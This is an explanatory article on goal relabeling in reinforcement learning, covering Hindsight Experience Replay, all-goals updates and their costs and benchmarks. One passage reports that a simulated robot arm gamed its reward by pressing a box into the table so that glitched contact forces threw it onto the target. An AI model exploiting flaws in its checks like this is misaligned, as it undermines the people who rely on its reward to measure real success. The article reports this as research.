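# Hindsight and goal relabeling: how experience gathered for one goal trains others, and what the gains show about goal-independent skill

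## Why one trajectory can teach many goals

Goal relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It applies to agents that take a goal as an input, such as the spot to which a robot should move a box. The agent records each attempt. Relabeling replaces the goal in that record with another, recalculates the attempt's rewards under the new goal, and trains the agent on the result. In the most common version, hindsight relabeling, the new goal is something the attempt actually achieved, so a failure at one goal becomes a success at another. The underlying idea dates from 1993. It became a standard tool after *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a simulated robot arm.

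### The arm and the box

In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, a current version of that simulation, the arm has to push a box to a target spot on a table with its gripper closed. It makes 25 decisions a second, and each attempt lasts 50 decisions, or two seconds. Suppose that on one attempt the target, A, is to the right of the box. The gripper hits the box off-centre, and the box slides to a spot, B, well short of A.

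The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here with 25 numbers for the positions and movements of the gripper and box. An action $a$ is a small displacement of the gripper. Each action leads to a next state $s'$, and the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state. One step $(s,a,s')$ is a transition, and the full sequence of transitions recorded in one attempt is a trajectory.

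A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because the target changes from attempt to attempt, the arm needs a goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a|s,g)$, which chooses an action $a$ based on both the state $s$ and the goal $g$ (three coordinates). The commanded goal is the one the simulator gave the arm at the start, which here is A. An achieved goal is one that the trajectory satisfied, whether or not it was commanded, which here is B.

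The reward in this task is −1 at each step when the box is 5 centimetres or more from the target, and 0 when it is closer. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it shows only whether the box has reached the target, not how far away it is. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. Since the agent receives −1 for every step before the box reaches the target, it does best by moving the box there quickly.

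Many methods learn a value function, $Q(s,a,g)$: the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on acts as well as possible for goal $g$. An agent with the right values needs no further cleverness, because it can take whichever action has the highest value for its goal. Q-learning, the classic method, estimates the values by nudging them after each transition:

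$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,g) + \alpha\left[r_g + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b,g)\right]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward under goal $g$, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The square bracket holds a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. An arm has infinitely many possible displacements, so in practice a second neural network proposes the best action in place of the maximum. Modern agents also store their transitions in a replay buffer, a memory from which they draw random batches, so they learn from each transition many times.

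### Why the commanded goal alone teaches so little

Early in training the arm moves erratically. In most attempts the box never comes near the target, and every transition in the buffer has the same reward, −1. If every action in every state earns −1 and leads to more of the same, all the values settle at $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −50 for a discount of 0.98. These values are consistent with all the data but rank no action above any other, so the agent has to wait for an accidental success. Even then, each update carries the effect of that success back only one step.

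Andrychowicz and colleagues tested how severe this problem is. They placed both the box and the target at random in a 30-centimetre square, discarded starts where the box was already in place, and allowed a tolerance of 7 centimetres. A standard algorithm that trained only on commanded goals failed to learn this task, and it also failed to learn to slide a puck to a distant spot or lift a box into the air. In a puzzle where the agent flips switches one at a time until a row of them matches a target row, a standard Q-network succeeded with up to 13 switches. With 40 switches there are about a trillion configurations, so the agent will in practice never see a reward other than −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that methods that push an agent to seek out novel states do not solve this problem, because the space is too big to search.

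Engineers often reward the arm for getting closer to the goal, but the evidence on whether this works for these tasks is mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a range of distance-based rewards and solved none of the three tasks with them. Sometimes the arm learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. A year later, in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) ran the same algorithm on revised versions of the tasks and found that, without relabeling, it typically learned more easily from a distance-based reward than from a sparse one. Even when distance-based rewards help, they waste much of the data, because two seconds of experience of how a box moves when pushed are used to learn about only one target.

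The waste matters more as the number of goals grows. In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) trained agents in a grid world with 5,728 possible goals. An agent that updated only on the goal it was pursuing mastered almost none of them, while agents with the same network that updated on many goals at once mastered them all.

### The goal is missing from the physics

The remedy rests on one fact about where the goal enters. Starting from state $s_0$, the probability that the arm produces a particular trajectory under goal $g$ is

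$$p(\tau \mid s_0, g) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The goal appears only in the policy terms. It affects what the arm does, but a given push at a given point on the box sends it in the same direction whether the goal is A or B. The recorded transition is therefore valid evidence about that push for every goal. Only the reward depended on A, and we can recompute it for another goal by comparing the box's position in $s'$ with the new target.

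Suppose the agent keeps its values in a table, every entry starts at −10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.98. Take the push that carried the box into the 5-centimetre zone around B. For the commanded goal A, the reward is −1 and the new value is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−1 − 9.8) = −10.08. For B, the reward is 0. If the attempt counts as finished on arrival, there is no future value to add, and the new value is 0.9 × (−10) + 0 = −9. That push now has a higher value for B than the other actions in its state. When the agent next replays the transition just before it, the best value in the next state is −9 instead of −10, so the earlier push's value for B also rises, to about −9.98, although the agent has learned nothing useful about A from either push.

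The arm chose these actions while aiming at A, so they are not the actions of a policy that aims at B. Relabeling therefore needs off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that a different policy gathered. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, call the policy that acts the behaviour policy and the policy being learned about the target policy. Q-learning can keep the two policies separate because of the maximum in its update. The bracket contains the value of the best next action for B, regardless of what the arm did next.

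The argument depends on three conditions, all of which the arm meets. First, changing the goal must not change how the world behaves. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, distinguish a goal, which changes only the reward, from a task, which may also change the dynamics. Moving the target gives the arm a new goal, while swapping in a heavier box gives it a new task. Second, the state must be complete enough. If an experimenter used the heavy box whenever the target was far away, and the arm could not sense weight, the recorded transitions would depend on the goal. Third, it must be possible to compute the reward for a goal that nobody commanded. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, list this access to the reward function as an explicit assumption. Computing the reward takes one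 line of code for a box on a table, but it may be most of the difficulty for a goal like "tidy the kitchen".

Relabeled experience can be valid for a new goal but contain little that helps reach it. An arm that always aims right will record few pushes to the left, and relabeling cannot add more. The argument also applies only to replacement goals chosen without looking at the trajectory's outcome. Hindsight relabeling uses the outcome to choose the goal, and Plappert and colleagues warned that this distorts the data when outcomes depend heavily on luck.

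### From tables to networks, 1993 to 2015

The idea is older than deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG learning for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. The method estimates a distance in place of rewards. This distance, $DG(s,a,g)$, is the expected number of steps from $s$ to $g$ if the agent starts with action $a$ and then takes the best route. The estimate is 0 when the agent is already at $g$. Otherwise, each transition moves it towards $1 + \min_b DG(s',b,g)$, which is one step plus the shortest estimated distance from the next state $s'$ to $g$.

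In a companion paper of the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling observed that this calculation depends on the relation between $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and that the goal is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". After each step, the agent can therefore update the distance to every possible goal, whichever one it was pursuing. This is called an all-goals update. Kaelbling reported that DG learning with these updates handled changing goals with a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed, though that comparison changes the learning rule as well as the number of goals updated at each step. Kaelbling also noted that the extra updates do not help with the agent's current goal. In a table, updating the entries for one goal does not change the entries for another, so the extra updates help only when the goal changes.

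Kaelbling conjectured that the method converges on the right answers. The guarantee for the Q-learning version is firmer. Veeriah and colleagues explain that, with a table and a suitable learning rate, the values for all goals converge to the optimal ones, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. But the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of goals, and the table grows with the square of the number of states.

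Horde, in 2011, applied the idea to a physical robot. Sutton and colleagues ran many small learners, called demons, on a single stream of sensor data. Each demon had its own reward, which could be anything the sensors supplied, so a goal no longer had to be a place. In one experiment, the robot spun randomly in place while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight had learned near-optimal behaviour after 100,000 steps. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000. Learning from shared experience therefore took about four times as many steps for any one goal, and it saved steps overall only because there were more than four goals. In another experiment, a demon learned from eight and a half hours of random wandering how to drive straight to a lamp.

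The demons shared data and a fixed, hand-built description of the sensor readings, but each still had its own weights, the adjustable numbers that a learner tunes. Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate learners with one network that takes the goal as an input, $Q(s,a,g;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a single set of weights used for every goal. They called it a universal value function approximator. Unlike a table, it can estimate values for goals it never trained on. In a maze of four rooms, they trained a network on goals in three of them and tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored 24% on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and optimal behaviour 100, so it did generalise, but only a little. In another grid world, a network that had trained on some goals learned new ones well from 1,000 samples, where a fresh network needed 100,000. Both tests trained the networks on correct values.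 When the network had to learn from raw experience, applying the Q-learning update to randomly chosen transitions and goals, training was prone to instability, though the network still generalised well once it had seen about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

Hindsight Experience Replay builds directly on this design, and so do most of its successors.

### Two questions

How an agent should reuse experience across goals is an engineering question about which goals to substitute, how many, and when the substitution misleads. A natural measure is the relabeling gain, which is the improvement in success, or the saving in experience, compared with the same training without relabeling.

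A capable policy surely contains a good deal of goal-independent skill, meaning competence that serves any goal. For example, the arm has to reach the box and get behind it whatever the target. But a tenfold speedup from relabeling would not show that nine tenths of what the arm learned was skill of this kind.

An all-goals update in Kaelbling's table can greatly reduce the experience needed, even though the table stores separate values for each goal. The reduction comes from data sharing, the use of the same recorded experience for several goals. Schaul and colleagues' network adds weight sharing, the use of the same parameters for several goals, which is possible without relabeling any transitions. The benefit of relabeling during training therefore doesn't measure how much of the finished policy's skill applies whatever the goal, so that skill needs to be measured separately.

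## Relabeling a trajectory step by step

Hindsight Experience Replay, a method Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds one operation to ordinary off-policy training. The agent still acts, stores its transitions and learns from random batches of them, but it also stores each transition again under goals it was not pursuing at the time.

### The procedure

One round of training runs as follows:

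1. The simulator draws a start state and a commanded goal $g$. The agent acts for a whole attempt, following its current policy for $g$ with some random variation.
2. The agent stores each transition $(s,a,s')$ in the replay buffer, together with $g$ and the reward under $g$.
3. For each transition, the agent picks one or more replacement goals $g'$. In the simplest version there is only one, the goal that the last state of the attempt satisfies.
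4. The agent computes the reward under $g'$ and stores the transition again with $g'$ in place of $g$.
5. The agent draws random batches from the buffer and updates its networks, treating commanded and replacement goals alike.

For the robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated between 16 attempts and 40 updates, with each update using a batch of 128 transitions. To keep the arm trying new things, they made a fifth of its training actions completely random and added a little noise to the rest.

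Step 5 uses the usual learning rule, so any off-policy algorithm will work. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN) for a puzzle with discrete actions. For the arm's continuous movements, they used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a second network outputs the actions.

The update in step 4 uses the goal twice, in the value of the recorded action, $Q(s,a,g)$, and in the value of the best next action, $\max_b Q(s',b,g)$. The replacement goal has to go into both. Otherwise the agent would estimate a push's value for spot B using the value of the next action for spot A.

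### What the agent needs in advance

The procedure needs a reward that the agent can compute for any goal, and a map $m$ from states to goals such that every state $s$ satisfies the goal $m(s)$. For the arm, $m(s)$ is the position of the box, which makes up three of the 25 numbers in the state.

Plappert and colleagues built both requirements into a software interface in 2018. At every step, their simulator returns the commanded goal and the achieved goal along with the usual observation, and the training program can call the reward function with any pair of commanded and achieved goals. Stable Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, still requires this interface for relabeling, according to its documentation page *HER*.

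A bad choice of map can make the method much less effective, even for a task as simple as moving a box on a table. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, studied simulated arms that move cubes. In one task, the state has 28 numbers, including the speeds of the joints and the opening of the gripper, but the cube only has to be within 4 centimetres of its target. If the replacement goal is a complete future state, the agent learns that it has succeeded only when every joint matches too. Across their manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, agents trained on complete states succeeded 24.5% of the time, while agents whose goals kept only the numbers that the task depends on succeeded 60.6% of the time. In a point maze, where the state contains nothing irrelevant, both versions succeeded about 47% of the time.

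Whoever chooses those numbers has to know the task before training. Vélez García and colleagues therefore also trained agents that take a mask as an extra input, marking which numbers count for the current goal. These agents scored 55.0%, and a user can change what counts as success after training by changing the mask.

Matthews and colleagues interpret the requirements more strictly, so that rewards must be binary and each state must achieve exactly one goal. They also study settings where these conditions don't hold.

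### Four bits by hand

The switch puzzle, which Andrychowicz and colleagues call bit-flipping, is small enough to work through on paper. With four bits, the state is a string such as 0000. Each action flips one bit, and an attempt lasts four flips. The reward is 0 if the string after the flip matches the goal and −1 otherwise. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the commanded goal 0110 and flips the first bit, the fourth, the third, and then the fourth again.

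| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward for 0110 (commanded) | Reward for 1010 (achieved at the end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | fourth | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1001 | third | 1011 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1011 | fourth | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

The agent sees four identical rewards under the commanded goal. After relabeling, the last row contains a success, and further replays can pass its value back to the earlier rows one step at a time.

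This attempt is a poor demonstration of how to reach 1010, because steps 2 and 4 cancel out and two flips would have been enough. An agent that learned by copying its relabeled attempts would copy the detour. Q-learning can do better, because its update uses the value of the best next action instead of the recorded one. Once another attempt has shown that flipping the third bit turns 1000 into 1010, the direct route from the start is worth −1, while the detour is worth about −2.94 (−1 − 0.98 − 0.96, with a discount of 0.98). *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) reports experiments in which Q-learning outperformed copying on relabeled data. Simply combining the two made performance worse, and copying helped only when limited to actions that, by the learned values, brought the agent closer to the goal.

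An agent hardly needs relabeling for four bits, since there are only 16 strings and random flipping soon finds any of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues increased the number of bits, allowed as many flips per attempt as there were bits, and counted an attempt as a success if the target string appeared at any point. Their agent was a DQN with a single hidden layer of 256 units. It solved the puzzle up to 13 bits when it trained only on commanded goals, and up to 50 when it also trained on a copy of each attempt relabeled with its final string.

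Fifty bits allow about $10^{15}$ strings, so the agent could train on only a minute fraction of the possible goals. It must have generalised from the strings it produced to strings it had never seen. This is unusually easy in this puzzle because the same rule, flipping any bit that differs from the goal, solves every instance. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a distance-based reward also solves it. The result shows that a sparse reward can severely hinder learning and that relabeling can easily fix this, but it is weak evidence about harder problems.

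### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The simulated arm's tasks of pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box are a better test. The puck's target lay beyond the arm's reach, so the arm had to hit the puck with the right force. The tolerance for sliding was 20 centimetres instead of 7. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran every experiment five times, each with a different random seed.

DDPG, a standard algorithm, failed at all three tasks (pushing, sliding and lifting) without relabeling. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried 44 settings of a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, but with the bonus DDPG made some progress only on sliding. With relabeling and a good choice of replacement goals, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Training on eight processor cores took two and a half hours each for pushing and lifting, and six hours for sliding.

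The arm had some help. At first, no version of the method learned to lift the box, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded one state in which the gripper already held it and started half of the training attempts there. A year later, Plappert and colleagues didn't need to do this because they placed some targets on the table and others in the air. In the pushing task, the arm exploited a flaw in the simulator by pressing the box into the table so that the contact forces threw it onto the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped this by adding a penalty for overlapping objects, so the reward for pushing did not depend only on success or failure.

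Distance-based rewards failed on all three tasks, with or without relabeling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because such rewards punish clumsy early pushes and differ from what the researchers want, which is for the object to be within the tolerance at the end.

Plappert and colleagues later found that an agent with relabeling can learn from distance-based rewards on the revised tasks, but that it does better with sparse ones. Without relabeling, they saw the reverse. They think a sparse reward gives the network a simpler function to learn, because the network only has to separate success from failure. A distance-based reward also pushes the agent towards direct routes, when it might do better to get a proper grip on an object before turning it. The exact values matter even for sparse rewards. Zhang and Stadie report much better results with −1 for failure and 0 for success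 than with 0 and 1.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then moved the lifting policy to a physical robot without further training, and it succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had trained on exact box positions, but on the robot a separate network estimated the position from a camera image, and small errors in the estimate could make the policy fail. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five trials.

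Five trials are a small sample, since a policy that works 60% of the time would pass all five about one time in 13. The test was also easier because the policy never had to respond to what the real box did. The camera located the box once, at the start of each attempt, and the policy then ran in a simulator while the real arm copied the simulated joint angles. The trials do show that the learned movements were physically realistic enough to execute, which one could not take for granted in 2017.

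### Which goals to substitute, and how many

The final state is only one source of replacement goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies:

- *final* uses the goal achieved at the end of the attempt;
- *future* uses goals achieved later in the same attempt than the transition in question;
- *episode* uses goals achieved at any time in the same attempt;
- *random* uses goals achieved at any time in training so far.

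Every strategy except *final* draws $k$ replacement goals for each transition. In the four-bit example, *future* could relabel step 2 with 1001, 1011 or 1010, while *episode* could also use 1000. The agent was already at 1000 before step 2, so the recorded flip moves it away from that goal, and it never returns later in the attempt.

The *future* strategy did best. Every strategy except *random* solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly for any value of $k$, but only *future*, with $k$ at 4 or 8, did so for sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve.

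Simple counting shows part of the reason. Suppose that an attempt has $T$ steps, that each step achieves a different goal, and that each transition gets one replacement goal. With *final*, exactly one transition has a reward of 0. With *episode*, each transition has a $1/T$ chance of being paired with the goal it just achieved, so the average is also one. With *future*, counting the goal that the transition itself achieves, step $t$ has only $T-t+1$ goals to choose from, and the expected number of successes is

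$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{T-t+1} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}.$$

For an attempt of 50 steps this is about 4.5, so the *future* strategy supplies more than four times as many immediate successes. When a step does not reach the goal immediately, the recorded actions still lead to it.

The number $k$ also sets how much of the data is relabeled. Each transition enters the buffer once with its commanded goal and $k$ times with replacements, so the relabeled share is

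$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Relabeled transitions make up 80% of the stored data with $k=4$, 89% with $k=8$, and 94% with $k=16$. Performance fell when Andrychowicz and colleagues raised $k$ above 8, which they attributed to the shrinking share of ordinary data. They tested the agent on the commanded goals, and at $k=16$ only about one stored transition in 17 still has its commanded goal.

### One goal or several

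Relabeling can help even when only one goal matters. When Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the arm the same target in every attempt, DDPG with relabeling still did much better than DDPG without it. The arm learned even faster when the target varied between attempts, so they advise training on several goals even if only one is of interest.

A later paper, *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), complicates this advice. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, a relative of relabeling that needs no rewards. The agent learns to distinguish states that followed a given action from states elsewhere in the data, then chooses the actions most likely to lead to the goal. The researchers tested it on a spiral maze and three robot-arm tasks, such as putting a lid on a box. Random behaviour never succeeded in 400,000 attempts at the maze or 600,000 at each arm task. The researchers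 compared commanding the same hard goal in every attempt with mixing in easier goals that people had designed as stepping stones. The single hard goal led to considerably higher success rates in all four tasks, and the first success came after 3,000 to 16,000 attempts on average.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can train on different goals from the ones it pursues. Liu and colleagues had the agent pursue one goal but trained the policy on many states from the buffer as goals. Performance fell when they trained the policy on the one goal alone. Both results therefore support training on many goals, but they conflict on whether the agent should also pursue many.

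In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how one unreached goal can guide exploration. The policy moves the agent toward states whose learned representations resemble that of the goal. Training lowers this resemblance for states visited in failed attempts, so the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. A speedup from commanding several goals therefore depends on the algorithm and task, which limits what it can show about shared skill.

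### The implicit curriculum

The replacement goals get harder as the agent improves. An untrained arm nudges the box a few centimetres, so at first it learns about targets a few centimetres away. Once it can reach those, it pushes the box further when it aims at a distant target, and the next replacement goals lie further out. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. In an ordinary curriculum, a teacher orders the tasks from easy to hard and often has to control where each attempt starts, but here the order comes from the agent's own progress. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) adds that the replacement goals increasingly fall near the goals the agent is meant to reach.

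Andrychowicz and colleagues offered the curriculum as an interpretation and did not isolate its effect in an experiment. The curriculum also can only start from something the agent does by accident. If the gripper never touches the box, the achieved goal is the spot where the box already stood, and the agent learns nothing about pushing from the relabeled successes. Lyu and Sato (2024) point out in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start, and that the agent goes on learning about goals that are no use for the task.

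### Relabeling at storage or at sampling

The original procedure relabels each transition when storing it. With $k=4$, it stores five copies of each transition, so the million-entry buffer that Andrychowicz and colleagues used holds only 200,000 distinct transitions.

Many later programs store each transition once and relabel it when they draw it for a batch. With probability $k/(k+1)$, the program replaces the goal and recomputes the reward; otherwise it keeps the commanded goal. Plappert and colleagues list a relabeling probability of 0.8 among their settings, which corresponds to $k=4$. The average mixture of commanded and replaced goals is the same as when relabeled copies are stored, but with $k=4$ the buffer holds five times as much experience, and a transition can get a new goal each time it is drawn.

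Stable Baselines3 relabels transitions when it samples them. In a batch of 256, it relabels 204 and leaves the other 52 unchanged. Each new goal comes from later in the same attempt, so the code has to track where attempts begin and end, and it cannot draw a batch until the first attempt is over. An older version let users turn relabeling at sampling on or off, but the current version always does it this way.

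### What has lasted

The 2017 results come from small networks on tasks that no longer test the limits of the field, but the relabeling recipe is still in use. Stable Baselines3 uses *future* with $k=4$ by default and still demonstrates the method on bit-flipping, with 15 bits. It also offers *final* and *episode*, but has dropped the *random* strategy that its predecessor, Stable Baselines, included. Among recent research methods for robot arms, *ACDC* (2026) and *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still relabel with future achieved goals, and *GCHR* relabels up to 80% of the data.

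Lei and colleagues also ran DDPG with and without relabeling on the 2018 versions of the tasks. Relabeling raised success from 3.8% to 15.3% on lifting, from 7.0% to 10.2% on pushing, and from 0% to 23.4% on a task for a robot hand. The apparent benefit of relabeling depends heavily on when it is measured, and these gains are far smaller than those of 2017 probably because the figures come from early in training. Lei and colleagues' own method reached 60.5% on pushing in this comparison, but 99.5% after training in another of their experiments.

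The preference for 4 or 8 goals also appeared in a quite different kind of learner. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues (2025) added relabeling to a system modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. Four *future* goals worked best for bit-flipping and eight for a point maze, while *final* was ineffective. The ratio of relabeled to original data affected performance more than any other setting they varied. The agent struggled to learn with too little relabeled data, and its training became unstable with too much. They couldn't use *future* for discovering equations, because only the last state of an attempt is a complete equation. They instead used final states from other branches of the search, and 24 of these worked best.

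Lyu and Sato describe a broader mixture from an earlier exploration method, in which 40% of the goals come from the future of the same attempt and 30% are goals commanded in the past. The remaining 30% are split equally among the current commanded goal, goals achieved in the past, and temporary goals that the agent sets itself in order to explore. The original recipe is a special case of this mixture, with 20% commanded goals and 80% future goals.

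The largest change has come with offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of recordings without acting. These recordings often have no commanded goals, in which case every goal is a replacement. *OGBench* (2024), a standard set of offline tests, draws goals from a mixture of the current state, later states in the same trajectory, and random states from the whole dataset. Vélez García and colleagues trained their value functions with 20% current states, 50% later states and 30% random states as goals, and trained their policies with only later states. When the goal is the current state, the agent has succeeded immediately. Random goals were the weakest strategy in 2017 when used alone, but without commanded goals, they are the only ones in this mixture that the trajectory may not have led to.

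Researchers still adjust these proportions by hand. *OGBench* can pick later states with a probability that declines with their distance in time. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when trajectories are short and the decline is slow, this nearly always selects the last state. For a dataset of short maze trajectories, it therefore chooses later states uniformly and adds more random goals. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the rewards instead. Researchers using *OGBench* data usually count a success only at the exact recorded state that serves as the goal. This paper returns to the task's own reward function, so that irrelevant details of the state do not affect what counts as success.

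*Future* goals can also fail when the agent has to learn about something more specific than where it ended up. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains a value function that takes two goals, the final destination and a nearby subgoal from a plan. Relabeling the destination in hindsight works as usual, but when the subgoals were random later states instead of points on the current plan, the agent learned only one of the test mazes.

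## Updating on every goal at once

Hindsight relabeling usually trains on four or eight extra goals per transition. When the set of goals is finite, the agent can use every transition to train for every goal, as Kaelbling did with tables in 1993. Matthews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walk to the supermarket. If the walker passes a dentist, the walk is also a successful trip to the dentist. If the walker crosses a road that leads to the gym, the walk is also useful evidence about how to get there, and it shows how not to reach the office. Hindsight relabeling would train only on the dentist, whereas an all-goals update trains on every goal, so nobody has to choose substitutes to make sure the informative ones are included.

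### The price of relabeling with everything

Updating one more goal in a table means changing one more number, but a network that takes the goal as an input needs another forward pass to compute the value and another backward pass to correct the weights. With 512 goals, a batch of 256 transitions becomes 131,072 transition-goal pairs.

Veeriah and colleagues trained on many goals at each step instead of all of them. In their grid world, where a goal is a picture of the desired situation, the agent drew 32 transitions and 16 goals at every step and trained on all 512 combinations. Their network encodes the current picture and the goal picture separately and multiplies the two encodings together, so it encodes each picture only once, however many pairs it appears in. The agents took about 3 million steps to master all of the goals. When they withheld a fifth of the goals from training, the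 agents still reached 60% of the withheld goals.

In their comparison, the agent that trained only on its current goal mastered almost nothing, but some of the difference between the two agents may come from the amount of training. According to the main text, both made the same number of updates, but the appendix lists 16 transitions per step for the single-goal agent and 512 pairs for the other.

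Many-goals updates can also help with a task that has no goal state. On 49 Atari games, Veeriah and colleagues trained a standard agent to maximise its score while a second branch of the same network learned to reach screens from earlier play. The median score rose from 32.8% to 42.3% of human level. The second branch never chose an action, so the benefit probably came through the layers the two branches shared. Spending the first tenth of training on reaching arbitrary screens, before the agent saw any score, also raised the median, to 39.2%.

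### Values for every goal in one pass

The other way to reduce the computation is to move the goal from the network's input to its output. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2018) does this for goals that are places on a screen. Its network, Q-map, receives an image of the screen and outputs one grid of values for each action. Each cell shows how quickly the agent could get to that place if it began with that action.

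Q-map was trained on every possible transition in 2,317 small mazes and tested on ten new ones. The best version chose the correct first move for 99% of start-goal combinations. A network of similar size that took the goal as an input learned values that faded with distance from the agent, as if there were no walls. Q-map also outperformed this network on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a nearly perfect score.

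These results favour putting the goal at the output, but the batch size and network architecture also helped Q-map. One of its rivals on Sokoban also updated on all 100 goals, but every method had a batch size of 100, so the rival's whole batch came from one transition, while Q-map trained on 100 transitions with 100 goals each. The Q-map network that won on the mazes consisted entirely of convolutions. These apply the same small filter at every position of an image, which suits a problem where neighbouring goals have similar values. A version of Q-map that compressed the image into a list of numbers and expanded it again still beat the goal-input network, but it had trouble with goals far from the agent.

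Matthews and colleagues extended the idea from grids of places to any finite list of goals. They call their method Learning Everything all at Once, or LEO. The network receives only the state and outputs a table of values, with one entry for each combination of a goal and an action. For a transition $(s,a,s')$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\mathbf{R}(s') + \gamma \max_{b} \mathbf{Q}(s',b) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\right)^2.$$

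The bold symbols are vectors with one entry per goal. $\mathbf{R}(s')$ lists the reward for arriving in $s'$ under each goal. The maximum is separate for each goal because the best next action for finding coal may be the worst for finding water. This is ordinary Q-learning run in parallel for every goal. The commanded goal does not appear in the rule, and the agent uses it only when acting, to choose the action with the highest value for that goal.

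LEO saves computation because all the goals share every layer except the last, so 512 goals require a wider final layer but no additional passes through the network. Matthews and colleagues timed the alternatives on one graphics processor with 512 goals and the same underlying algorithm. LEO was 34% slower than learning about a single goal. Naive relabeling with all 512 goals had a throughput 264 times lower than LEO's, and the researchers left it out of their experiments because it was too slow to run.

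Learning about hundreds of goals from data gathered for other goals also made training less stable. LEO's value estimates often grew without limit until Matthews and colleagues restricted them to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns in their benchmark. They applied the same restriction to the methods they compared with LEO.

### Craftax with goals

That benchmark, CraftaxGC, adapts a survival game called Craftax, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, meets creatures and descends through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for every attempt and shows the agent only part of it. The agent will never see the same view twice, so a recorded state would be useless as a goal. Matthews and colleagues defined goals as conditions that a program can check, such as holding five pieces of wood, owning a stone pickaxe or having a furnace immediately to the right. A single state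 can satisfy all three, whereas hindsight relabeling usually assumes that each state achieves only one goal. The full game has 512 goals, and a simpler version, Craftax-Classic, has 136.

The agent receives a random goal from those it has achieved at least once, whether or not it was pursuing them at the time. When it succeeds, it gets another goal and continues from where it is. Each method ran five times with different random seeds.

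LEO is built on PQN, a recent form of Q-learning. Matthews and colleagues compared LEO with PQN without relabeling, PQN with hindsight relabeling, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that here learned only about commanded goals. To give hindsight relabeling a fair chance, they tried adding one to eight relabeled copies of each transition, with random goals, achieved goals or a mixture. The best recipe added two copies, one with a random goal and one with an achieved goal, and kept each replacement goal fixed over a whole stretch of trajectory. They chose this recipe on the 136-goal version, so another might have done better with 512 goals.

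On the small goal set, LEO beat plain PQN but lost to PPO and to PQN with hindsight relabeling. On the full game, LEO beat all three by a clear margin. PPO and plain PQN did poorly, and hindsight relabeling helped PQN only slightly. Most attempts at the full game never reach their commanded goal, so PPO and plain PQN have little to learn from, while LEO can learn as much from those attempts as from any others.

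### Why easy goals suffered

LEO made progress on many hard goals that the other methods hardly touched, but it often did worse than they did on easy ones, which the average doesn't show. Matthews and colleagues attribute the weaker results on easy goals to *late fusion*, which means that the network combines the state and the goal only near its end. A network that takes the goal as an input can use all of its layers for that goal, such as finding a tree. LEO's layers have to produce a description of the state that serves all 512 goals, even though the agent will use the values for only one of them.

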